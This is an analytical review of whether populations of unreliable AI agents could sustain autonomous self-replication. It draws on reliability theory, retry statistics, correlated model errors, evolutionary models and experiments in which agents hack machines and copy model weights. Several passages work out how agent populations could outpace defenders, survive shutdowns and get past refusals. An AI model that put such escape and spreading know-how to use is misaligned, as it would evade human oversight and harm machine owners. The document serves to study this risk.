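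John von Neumann studied a similar problem in lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He asked whether a machine could compute reliably if every part sometimes failed, including the parts that correct errors. *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (Leverentz and Thomas, 2018) summarises his answer, which is that enough redundancy can drive the machine's overall error rate towards zero.

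This works only if the parts are good enough to begin with. Suppose a component takes three independent inputs, each wrong with probability *η*, and outputs the majority, but gives the opposite answer with probability *ε*. Its output is wrong with probability

$$\eta' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3).$$

If *ε* is below 1/6, repeated layers of voting keep the error rate below one half. With *ε* = 1%, it settles at about 1.03%, however long the computation lasts. If *ε* is above 1/6, the error rate drifts towards one half, which makes the output no better than a coin toss. Evans and Schulman (2003) worked out the exact threshold for formulas built from components with any odd number of inputs in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*.

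So unreliable parts can make a reliable system, which weakens the argument that agents must be nearly perfect. But a circuit designer knows what each part should compute, and the result holds only if faults occur independently.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models. The test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Models that tried to write out the whole solution had failed beyond five or six disks.

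The researchers made separate calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no earlier history, and returned the next move and the new position. The system discarded answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong. It kept collecting answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of every other.

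If the right answer has probability *r* and a single wrong answer competes with it, the right one wins by a lead of *k* votes with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-r}{r}\right)^k},$$

provided that *r* is above one half. With *r* = 99%, a lead of three cuts the error rate to about one in a million per move, which still leaves only a 34% chance of a perfect solution. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than this, so three votes were enough, and the system solved the puzzle without an error.

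The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost for *s* steps grows as *s* ln *s*. The experiment needed at least three calls per move, or more than three million in all. Asking for several moves per call would have raised the cost exponentially, because long sequences of answers rarely match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that their chosen model saved thousands of dollars over the other commercial models they considered.

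The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The researchers supplied a correct strategy, a short description of the disks contained everything the next call needed, and ordinary software could compare the answers exactly. The steps were about equally difficult, and the model seldom repeated an error on the same step. When it answered the same 10,000 sampled steps twice, it got none of them wrong both times. The system also voted before making each move, so a rejected answer changed nothing. An agent setting up a copy of itself would have to find its own strategy and deal with machines whose state it only partly knows. It could vote on a command before running it, but the vote couldn't establish whether the command would do what the agent expects.

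*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) finds that the experiment and the theory of error-correcting codes share a structure but not an exact mechanism. The paper's own theory assumes sound checks of each part of the work. It doesn't cover agents that debate one another, because such agents can be persuasive but wrong.

Step-by-step voting can fail when a model usually gets a particular step wrong. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the method on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces must swap places. With o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, it failed on puzzles larger than 11 pieces a side (143 moves). Most steps had almost no errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, and taking more votes only reinforced the wrong move. The researchers then had the model look eight moves ahead whenever its answers for a step disagreed, because a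 bad move often led to a visible contradiction later. With this change, it solved 195-move puzzles in 76% of runs. A single step that an agent consistently gets wrong can therefore matter more than its average accuracy on the rest. The difficult steps differed between models, so a second model might get past a step that stops the first.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The calculations for chains of steps assume that an early mistake doesn't change the agent's later accuracy. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best model in the main comparison fell below 50% overall accuracy within 15 turns.

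To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models were almost perfectly accurate after an error-free history but still became less accurate after one with errors. A language model learns to continue text in a likely way, and a history full of wrong answers makes another wrong answer more likely.

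Models that reason at length before answering did much better. The reasoning versions of Qwen3, a family of open models, kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. GPT-5 could add more than 2,100 numbers in a single turn at 80% accuracy, or about 99.99% per step if errors are independent. Majority voting helped only slightly. The test gave no credit for correcting a mistake, so it may understate how well agents cope when errors are easy to undo.

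Follow-up work suggests that the type of task matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models only had to add one to a written counter at each step, and the counter stayed accurate where the running total had failed. Inserting extra text harmed the counter far more than the processing of single steps. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that models often repeat wrong answers they have already seen and become more confident in them. Performance fell by 10% to 62%, and more capable models were not clearly less susceptible.

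The pattern also appears in realistic work. Rahman and colleagues found that an agent was 11 to 14 times as likely to take a wrong step after a wrong step as after a correct one. Part of that ratio may reflect difficult tasks, since wrong steps would cluster on them even if none caused another. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes tests in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business for very long periods. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a loop of errors in some runs and rarely recovered. In a population, such an agent would count as lost even if its hardware kept running.

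Errors of this kind make retries less useful than independent tries would be. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents built on small models tend to repeat the call that just failed. Sinha and colleagues found that removing the history reduced the effect, but their task had no external environment that a mistake could change. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) examines agents whose mistakes persist in their environment. An agent that forgets it filled a disk or changed a setting has lost the information it needs to repair the damage, so a successful restart has to reset both the environment and the history. A new copy on a fresh machine starts with both clean, unless its parent passes on notes that contain the error.

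## Do many copies help if they share the same weaknesses?

Many attempts make up for a low success rate only if failures are random, so that another attempt at the same task might succeed. Suppose two agents each score 30% on a test that allows one attempt per task. The first has a 30% chance of succeeding at every task, so it has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts at any of them. The second always succeeds on 30% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so its score is still 30% after ten attempts. If setting up a copy is one of the tasks the second agent always fails, a thousand copies making a thousand attempts each will produce no new copies.

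### What repeated attempts have achieved

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. On a set of real software problems, where the limit was 250 attempts, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt, about 30% with five, and 56% with 250. If every problem had been equally hard for the model, five attempts would have solved 58%.

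Models that score near zero on one attempt can gain very different amounts from more attempts. On programming-contest problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, while the small models in the Pythia family still solved none after 10,000. A problem counts as solved here if any attempt is right, which assumes the right one can be recognised. On a set of maths problems, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share solved in this sense from 82.9% to 98.4%, but methods that had to choose an answer without an exact check gained less than one percentage point.

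Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues explained why the average improves so slowly in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). If each attempt at a problem has a chance *p* of success, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially as *k* grows. They confirmed this for individual maths problems, but the average over all the problems followed a power law, which falls much more slowly. This happens because the easy problems are soon solved, and those with success rates close to zero make up more and more of the remaining failures.

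A simple case shows the size of the effect. Suppose success rates range evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. The average failure rate after *k* attempts is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

If success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100% across tasks, 9% of tasks remain unsolved after ten attempts, compared with 0.1% if the success rate is 50% on every task. Halving the remaining failures then takes about twice as many attempts. More generally, if the density of success rates $p$ near zero is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, the share of tasks still unsolved after $k$ attempts eventually falls in proportion to $k^{-b}$. With $b = 0.5$, halving it takes four times as many attempts.

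Agents that work over many steps show the same dependence on the task. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, analysed 147,002 runs by coding agents in four combinations of model and scaffold. Their measure was the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 if they always share an outcome. It came to between 0.71 and 0.82. If this correlation is *ρ*, an agent that has just failed at a task succeeds on the next try with an average probability of

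$$p(1-\rho).$$

If the average success rate is 30% and the correlation between outcomes (*ρ*) is 0.8, the chance of success is only 6% after a failure, compared with 86% after a success.

Abandoning bad attempts early didn't help these agents either. Srinivasan and colleagues trained several predictors on the first 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of each attempt. Among attempts at the same task, the predictors identified which would fail no better than chance. With a fixed token budget, letting an attempt continue solved more tasks at a lower cost than starting over in 216 of 224 comparisons.

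A run of failures doesn't prove that a task is impossible, though. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed all eight runs on 83 of 128 tasks. Modified versions of the agent then made eight more runs at each of those 83 tasks and solved seven of them at least once. The paper doesn't attribute these successes to the modifications, because an agent with a 10% success rate has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row. A population can sustain itself at a much lower success rate. If each agent makes a hundred attempts to copy itself, it needs to succeed just over 1% of the time, and a tester would have to see about 300 failures in a row to rule out that rate with 95% confidence.

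Current leading models still gain from retries, but by very different amounts. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave agents four attempts at each of 250 security-repair tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 138 tasks every time and another 44 at least once. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 132 every time and another 66 at least once, so it solved more overall. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was 6.6 percentage points behind Astra on single attempts but slightly ahead after four. A model that scores lower on single attempts could therefore be the better replicator if its failures vary more between attempts.

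The gains from repeated attempts can also run out quickly. On 29 game tasks in *CUA-SWE* (2026), a test of visual software engineering, Astra solved 11 on the first attempt, 17 within two and 18 within three. If all the tasks had been equally difficult, we would have expected it to solve 22 within three.

### Different models, same mistakes

Identical copies are the clearest case of shared weakness. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, asked three copies of a model to infer a teammate's hidden rules or preferences. The error rate was 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and 11% for the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5, but the chance that all three copies misread the same teammate fell only from 16% to 9%. If the copies' errors had been independent, those chances would have been 3.4% and 0.15%, so the stronger model's remaining mistakes were mostly shared by all three copies.

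Shared errors can also be useful. Suppose two components each fail 20% of the time. If both have to work, the pair fails 36% of the time when errors are independent, but only 20% when the components always fail together. If one working component is enough, the pair fails 4% of the time when errors are independent and 20% when the components always fail together. Shared errors therefore help a single attempt, whose steps must all succeed, and hurt a group of copies that needs only one success.

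A population could try to avoid shared weaknesses by using several models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but more accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

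Kim and colleagues then simulated a labour market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with only 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting, where the errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

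Retrying removes only the random part of an error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 models for rough numerical estimates. Each model's repeated answers to a question scattered independently around that model's average. But the averages were wrong, and the errors of different models correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Collecting more answers from copies of one model would bring their combined answer closer to the model's average, which may be far from the truth.

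Pairwise correlations also don't show how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter, as they would be if their errors were independent. All three could still be wrong together on as many as a quarter of the questions or on none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore measured joint failure directly. All 67 models in the study were wrong on the same 17 of 330 competition-maths problems. That is 5.2%, about twice the share predicted from their pairwise correlations, though the figure is imprecise because it rests on so few problems. No method of choosing among the models' answers could solve any of those 17.

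Some mixtures of models share fewer weaknesses than others. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between two of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an openly available one was only 0.07. Mixing leading models from different companies may therefore help a population less than mixing strong models with weaker ones, although the weaker models may be too poor at replication to be useful.

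In CWE-bench, three leading models from different companies each solved 193 to 198 of the 250 tasks within four attempts, and together they solved 226. If their failures had been independent, only two or three tasks would have remained unsolved, instead of 24. A mix of models can get past some obstacles that would stop any one of them, but fewer than if the models failed independently.

### Failures with a common cause

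Copies in a real population would share their safety training as well as their mistakes, so if that training makes the model refuse to replicate, many copies may refuse. Prompts and circumstances could still make some of them behave differently.

Suppliers are another shared cause of failure. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists hosting companies, model providers and payment services among those who could shut agents down, and each may serve a large share of a population. If there is a 2% chance each month that a supplier's decision ends every copy, the population has a 78% chance of surviving a year, whether it has ten members or ten thousand. Agents that can change suppliers are less exposed. The post gives the example of Emotet, a family of malicious software. In 2021 police from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests, but within a year it was spreading again.

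Defenders can also link attempts that would otherwise be independent, because they may learn from one failure and block all later attempts of the same kind. Suppose each failed attempt leads them to close an approach to every agent with probability *c*. The number of copies that the whole population can expect to make before this happens is

$$\frac{p}{c(1-p)}.$$

With a success rate of 6% and a *c* of 2%, this comes to about three copies. A thousand agents using the same approach gain no more from it than one agent would, and they exhaust it a thousand times faster.

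The formula assumes that the fix takes effect immediately and everywhere. If the agents make a thousand attempts before defenders react, they can expect to produce 60 copies, and some machine owners may install the fix late or never. Speed and a variety of approaches are therefore more useful against defenders who learn. Benchmarks don't measure this because the task stays the same on every attempt, so pass@k can overstate what repetition would achieve against people who respond.

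### Can selection repair unreliable agents?

Natural selection might seem to solve the problem of unreliable agents, since copies that work better leave more descendants. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, starts from a standard result in biology, the Price equation. Let *f* be an agent's fitness, the number of copies it can expect to leave because of what it inherited. From one generation to the next, average fitness changes by

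$$\Delta \bar f = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{\bar f} + \text{average change from parent to copy}.$$

The average on the right gives more weight to parents that leave more copies. The variance term is the effect of selection. If half the agents have a fitness of 1 and half have 2, selection raises the average from 1.5 to about 1.67 in one generation. If all agents are the same, the variance is zero and selection has no effect. Some identical copies will still have more descendants by luck, but those descendants inherit no advantage.

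Exact copies of a model have the same weights, so differences within the population have to come from something else, such as prompts, notes, scaffolds, further training or a mix of models. Agents also have to pass these differences on to their own copies. Without new differences, selection can only make the best existing version more common.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested what happens when language models do inherit differences. The first models were tiny, and each wrote out a text that was both the program for training its offspring and the text the offspring learned to write. Copying mistakes became mutations. A population of 100 started from a deliberately poor copier, which produced exact copies only 5.5% of the time. After 16 generations, selection had raised that share to 92%. But for three generations only 7 to 12 members of the population worked at all,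 and all 88 that worked in the last generation carried the same two mutations.

The population became more reliable by becoming more uniform. This is risky when failures share a cause, because selection for the version that currently replicates best also removes versions that might have survived a different defence later.

Mutating the weights directly worked much worse. Hintze ran 400 populations of models with about 11,000 weights each, using four mutation rates. On a simple task, average performance rose from 50% to no more than about 60%. At the highest rate, which changed about one weight per copy on average, most populations died out. Twelve others survived because they lost the instruction that caused mutations and went back to making exact copies. These models were millions of times smaller than a leading language model, so the results show what can go wrong but are weak evidence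 of how often it would happen in larger models.

Harris's model covers AI systems that design their successors, with humans deciding how much computing power each lineage receives. A successor may differ greatly from its parent, and a successful system can design poor successors, so average fitness need not rise. Harris shows that average fitness does approach the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every system has the same positive chance of producing an exact, "locked" copy of itself. Exact copying can't create improvements, but it preserves them. A self-sustaining population would have no human allocating its resources, but it would still need to preserve its successful versions by exact copying.

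### How accurately agents have to copy what they inherit

If copying is too inaccurate, a population loses improvements faster than selection can spread them. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out where this happens. Suppose the best type in a population carries *L* units of heritable information, copies each unit correctly with probability *q*, and leaves *σ* times as many offspring as the other types. A share $q^L$ of its offspring are exact copies, so it can hold its place only if $\sigma q^L > 1$. When *q* is close to 1, this means

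$$L < \frac{\ln \sigma}{1-q}.$$

If the best type leaves twice as many offspring as the others and copying introduces one error per thousand units, the limit is a length of about 693 units. Beyond that length, its faulty descendants replace it, even though it still leaves the most offspring.

Ordinary file copying makes far fewer errors than this threshold allows, for both personality files and weights. For example, a personality file of about 50,000 characters with a twofold advantage could tolerate one error in every 72,000 characters.

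The threshold could matter if agents rewrote their instructions from memory. It would then make sense to count errors per instruction, since most misspelled characters do no harm. If an agent has a 1% chance of losing or garbling each instruction, a version with a twofold advantage can maintain only about 69 instructions. An agent that copies the old file and adds a few lines avoids most of this loss.

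Eigen's formula assumes random, independent errors and a very large population. It doesn't fit note editing or further training well, because an agent edits its notes deliberately, sometimes improving them, and training changes many weights together. The formula's threshold also concerns which type prevails, and a population could survive even if that type were only good enough.

Copying the text accurately doesn't guarantee a capable copy, either. Hintze also had a real language model with 600 million parameters train a new one on its own output. After about two billion tokens, the new model could reproduce the replication program well enough for most of its offspring to work. But its benchmark scores beat guessing by only about a third as much as its parent's did.

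### Agents defined by text files

The 2026 debate about selection has centred on agents that differ only in small text files and call someone else's model. *Personality Self-Replicators* argues that such agents would evolve easily because they change their files whenever they add a note, can combine parts of different files, and usually still work after a change. Hintze's programs were more fragile. In the simplest one, which was almost all code, every mutation in the offspring tested was fatal. The post predicts that the versions that spread best will become more common, so over time the agents would become better at spreading and more inclined to do it.

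An agent's inclination to spread may be easier to change than its reliability. A few lines of text could make it try to spread ten times as often. Selection could then push a population above the threshold for sustaining itself without making any single attempt more reliable.

The post says that the underlying model limits how capable the agents can become. Evidence from coding agents suggests there is room to improve below that limit. Srinivasan and colleagues compared two scaffolds running the same model on 7,102 tasks and found average success rates of 47% and 33%, but tasks that were hard with one scaffold tended to be hard with the other. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, even the most successful change to the small agent did not alter its results on 93 of the 128 tasks. Better instructions might get an agent through a task that it sometimes completes, but if the model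 lacks an essential ability, agents will fail whichever text files they have, so selection can't favor better ones. Switching to a stronger model would raise the limit, but that improvement would come from the company that trained the model.

One objection to the evolutionary argument is that early populations may be too uniform. The descendants of a single agent start with the same files and model. Suppose half of them have an *R* of 1.9 and half 2.1. Ten generations of selection, enough that one agent could become about a thousand, would raise the average only from 2 to about 2.05. If the two halves had an *R* of 1 and 3, three generations would raise the average to over 2.9. The speed of selection therefore depends on how much *R* varies between agents, which nobody has measured in such a population.

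Agents that write useful notes could improve without selection. In the Price equation, this improvement is the average change from parent to copy, which can be positive even if all the parents are identical. Anthropic's small models improved this way after reading their predecessors' notes, though only within what the model could already do with good advice.

*Personality Self-Replicators* argues that defenders might be able to suppress such agents early, but that this could become much harder once selection has begun. If early populations are uniform, defenders would have another reason to act quickly, because a single fix would work against nearly all of the agents.

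## What success rates have replication experiments found?

In published experiments, agents have made a working copy in 0% to 90% of their attempts. The rates vary because the experiments used different models and different tasks. Some researchers gave the agent a machine to copy itself to, while others made it break into one. An agent with a success rate of *p* needs 1/*p* attempts to leave one copy on average, and more than that for its population to grow.

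### Copying to a machine the agent can already use

In the earliest tests, METR, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had agents install a small open model chosen by the testers rather than copy themselves, according to Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*. Even so, METR's first agents completed only the easiest tasks in the 2023 pilot, and Google's Gemini 1.0 models completed none of DeepMind's tasks.

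Pan and colleagues at Fudan then had open models install their own weights and scaffold on a second machine. They reported the first successes in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* gives the success rates as 50% for a Llama model from Meta and 90% for a Qwen model from Alibaba. At those rates, the Llama model would need two attempts per copy on average, and the Qwen model just over one. Because each system had only ten trials, the results are compatible with true rates from 24% to 76% for the Llama model and from 60% to 98% for the Qwen model. The group later extended the result to more than ten models, including some with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer.

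These agents already had access to the second machine. A login step on the researchers' local network stood in for renting a computer from a cloud company. An agent outside the laboratory would have to obtain the machine first. If it obtained a usable machine in one try out of ten and then copied itself 90% of the time, each attempt would have a 9% chance of success, and it would need about 11 attempts per copy on average.

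### Scores on separate components

AISI's RepliBench covers more of the job but tests it in pieces. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues wrote 86 tasks in 20 families, and the strongest result that later papers quote is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20. Those scores are pass@10. If every task in a family is equally hard and the tries are independent, a pass@10 of 50% means a success rate per attempt of only

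$$1-(1-0.5)^{1/10} \approx 6.7\%.$$

If the model instead solves half the tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest, its average success rate per attempt is 50%. The score is therefore consistent with any average per-attempt rate from 6.7% to 50%.

This range widens when an agent has to combine the components. An agent that must complete four in a row, with one try at each, would succeed on average once in 16 attempts if its success rate were 50% per component, and once in about 50,000 if it were 6.7%. Black and colleagues concluded that the five models they tested didn't yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded on many components and were improving quickly.

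AISI has since reported that success in its self-replication evaluations rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. These evaluations measure the capabilities that replication requires, rather than the share of attempts that end in a new copy. A model that scores 60% may still have a much lower chance of completing the whole sequence, so the figure can't be used as *p* in *R* = *np*. AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously.

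*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found that the Fudan group's 2025 experiments made autonomous replication weakly plausible and that RepliBench made it weakly implausible. These results conflict less than they appear to, because Fudan's agents completed a fairly short sequence of steps from beginning to end, while RepliBench tested a wider range of skills separately. A model could do well on the Fudan sequence and still do badly on parts of RepliBench.

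### Breaking in and then copying

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested hacking and self-replication together. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to take control of a machine and then install a working model and scaffold on it. The researchers ran more than a thousand trials. They told the agent which machine to attack, and each machine had one simple security flaw and no defences.

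The most detailed results are for Qwen3.5-122B, an open model with 122 billion parameters. In the first stage, the original agent attacked the first target. When an attempt succeeded, the researchers saved the state of the new copy's machine. The second stage started from that saved state, and the copy attacked a different target. Copies from the second stage then attacked a third set of targets.

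| Stage | Working copies, refusals excluded | Attempts per copy | 95% range | Attempts per copy, refusals included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 of 47 (19%) | 5 | 3 to 10 | 14 |
| Second | 10 of 114 (9%) | 11 | 6 to 21 | 11 |
| Third | 6 of 94 (6%) | 16 | 8 to 34 | 70 |

The ranges treat the runs as independent, which is generous, since the runs used 22 versions of the prompt and several set-ups.

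These rates are low, but the attempts are short. According to Air and colleagues, one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. If failed attempts take equally long, an agent with the third-stage rate would need to survive about twelve hours to replace itself. The researchers cite a median of ten days before companies detect an intruder, which would leave time for about 320 attempts and some 20 copies. However, the agent would need to keep finding suitable machines. The ten-day median is also for intrusions in general, and an agent that moves a hundred gigabytes of weights and then keeps expensive processors busy might be detected sooner.

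#### Should refusals count as failures?

Qwen3.5-122B refused to carry out the task in 77 of 124 runs at the first stage, none of 114 at the second and 327 of 421 at the third. An agent that refuses has not made a copy, so the last column of the table is arguably the right one for a population. But a refusal ends a run early, after far less than an hour of work, so 70 attempts that mostly end in refusals take much less time than 70 full attempts.

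The swing from 0% to 78% in the same model also suggests that refusals depended more on how the researchers described the task than on chance, so failures would be correlated among agents with the same instructions. The researchers chose the mix of prompts, but in a real population each agent would pass its instructions to its copies, and instructions that had just produced a copy would presumably tend to work again. An average refusal rate would therefore describe individual lines of agents poorly, because one line might rarely refuse while another, with different instructions, might stop at its first member.

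#### Did the copies get worse, or did the targets get harder?

The success rate fell from 19% to 9% to 6% over the three stages. Suppose this happened because the copies themselves were deteriorating, and every agent made twelve attempts. An original would leave 2.3 copies on average, each of those would leave 1.05, and each member of the next generation would leave only 0.8. The population would grow at first, then die out if the rate stayed at that level or kept falling.

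An exact copy of the weights can't be less capable than the original. But the attacker and the target both changed at each stage, so the overall rates can't separate a problem with the copies from a harder target. The results for individual steps tell us more:

| Stage | Took control of the machine | Then started the copying job | Then produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 of 47 (64%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
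| Second | 107 of 114 (94%) | 57 of 107 (53%) | 10 of 57 (18%) |
| Third | 90 of 94 (96%) | 29 of 90 (32%) | 6 of 29 (21%) |

The later targets were, if anything, easier to break into. Nearly all of the decline comes from the copying, which has little to do with the security flaw that differed between targets. At the first stage, all nine agents that transferred the weights ended up with a working model. At the second stage, 10 of the 22 that transferred them did, and at the third, 6 of 16.

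One plausible explanation is the state of the attacker's own machine. The researchers prepared the first machine, but earlier agents set up the later ones however they could, and the next agent had to find its way around the result. If so, each copy would inherit a disordered set-up along with the weights. But success rates at the second and third stages were similar, so the harm might occur only once, when agents leave the machine the researchers prepared, and not accumulate. The samples are also small, so the difference between the first two stages could well be chance. The runs that avoided refusal at the third stage may not be typical either. Researchers could settle the matter by sending original agents against the later targets and copies against the first one.

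Many of the failures look fixable. The agent that took control was supposed to hand the copying over to a second agent, but in at least half of the runs at the first and third stages it never did. Air and colleagues attribute most later failures to agents running out of working memory or to transfers timing out. If every handover had happened and the extra runs had succeeded as often as the others, the rates would have been 38%, 16% and 20%, or three to six attempts per copy. A better scaffold might therefore change the requirement more than a better model would.

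#### A stricter test

In the ordinary first-stage runs, an attempt counted as successful once the new model answered requests. That isn't quite a copy by the definition used here, because nothing had yet started the new agent working. In a stricter version, the agent also had to launch its successor against the next target. Qwen3.5-122B managed this in 2 of 32 runs, or one copy per 16 attempts, and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16. With so few successes, the larger model's true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 20%, so it's hard to say how much the extra step lowers the success rate.

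Qwen3.6-27B, the best open model in the study and one of the smallest, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, or one in three, and needs only a single data-centre processor. Given one prompt at the start, it also replicated through a chain of four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped the experiment. If every link had the one-in-three chance measured at the first stage, three copies in a row would succeed once in 27 tries. A completed chain shows that the whole process can work without help, but not how often it would.

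### Why 81% is not Claude's reproduction rate

The highest rate in the Palisade study belongs to Claude Opus 4.6, which produced a working model in 29 of 36 runs. Two earlier versions, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, had managed 6% and 16%. All three took control of the target in nearly every run they didn't refuse, and almost the whole improvement came in installing and starting the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 runs, after GPT-5 had failed in all 47 and GPT-5.1 in all 85. (Even 85 failures in a row leave room for a true rate of up to 3.5%, which would be enough for a population whose members get thirty or more attempts each.)

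Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, and the Opus 4.6 agent in this experiment had no access to them, so it installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B instead. It succeeded 81% of the time, but each success produced a Qwen agent, so the next generation would replicate at Qwen's rate.

If Opus makes ten attempts, it leaves about eight Qwen agents. If each of those also makes ten attempts, it leaves on average 1.9 copies at the first-stage rate but only 0.6 at the third-stage rate. Opus's 81% success rate therefore determines the number of founders but doesn't affect whether the population can sustain itself afterwards. If *R* is below 1, starting with eight founders only delays extinction, unless Opus keeps running and supplying new ones.

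Projections of growth are extremely sensitive to this distinction. Suppose an attempt takes 45 minutes, so that twelve hours allow sixteen rounds of attempts, and suppose that no agent is ever lost. If every copy succeeded 81% of the time, one agent would become

$$1.81^{16} \approx 13{,}000.$$

If the original succeeds 81% of the time but its copies succeed only 19% of the time, there would be about 65 copies after twelve hours. If the copies succeed 6% of the time, there would be about 21. A simulator that outputs 13,000 copies in twelve hours from this starting point in effect gives every Qwen copy Claude's abilities. To maintain an 81% success rate in later generations, the copies would need Opus's weights or a way to keep paying for access to Opus.

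The calculation also assumes an unlimited supply of suitable targets. A population growing this fast would pass a thousand members in under nine hours, and each would need a separate machine that is vulnerable, reachable and powerful enough to run the model.

### A week on a closed network

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports on a population of agents, whereas Palisade measured attempts one at a time. In each of fifteen runs, the University of Toronto team released one agent into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines and left it for seven days. The agents used an open model from 2025 that fits on a single processor. On average, they took control of 23 machines per run and set up copies on 20, and the longest lines of copies reached seven generations.

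The agents took control of their target in 44% of attempts, and 88% of the machines they controlled ended up with a working copy. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of about 39%, or between two and three attempts per copy. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, gets a similar figure, about 37%, by multiplying the success rates of three stages.

The 88% figure depended heavily on the scaffold. The model kept making errors when it had to install everything itself, so the researchers wrote tools that handled the routine parts of copying and left the model to deal with whatever went wrong. Without those tools, an agent using the same model would need more attempts.

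The results give some support to the view that many attempts can make up for frequent failure. When one agent failed on a machine, others tried, each with a somewhat different approach, and Guan and colleagues credit this persistence for most of the spread. But some machines were harder than others and received a disproportionate share of the attempts. As a result, the success rate is 44% when every attempt counts equally, as above, but 52% to 55% when averaged across machines. After a week, agents in a typical run had still not spread to about ten of the 33 machines, because they nearly always failed on the hardest ones.

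The number of copies rose roughly in a straight line at first and then levelled off, and it took about five days to reach half the network. If the copies had replicated independently, each adding successful attempts at a constant rate, growth should have sped up until machines became scarce. Agents reserved targets to avoid duplicating one another's work, and they probably compromised the easiest machines first, but it isn't clear how much either slowed the spread.

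A reproduction number can't be estimated from such a run. Twenty copies descended from one founder, so the 21 agents made an average of 0.95 copies each. Any population that starts from one agent and stops growing will show an average just below 1, however many copies it could have made with more machines. No agent was removed during the week either, so the experiment doesn't show how long each would have lasted.

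#### Most of the copies had no model of their own

Only five of the 33 machines were meant to be powerful enough to run a language model. Agents on the other machines had to send their requests to a model elsewhere. In the main runs, the researchers ran the models on a shared pool of processors because they didn't have enough to equip every simulated network. Those runs therefore didn't test whether agents could set up a model themselves. In separate tests, agents set up the complete system, including the model, in 22 of 32 attempts.

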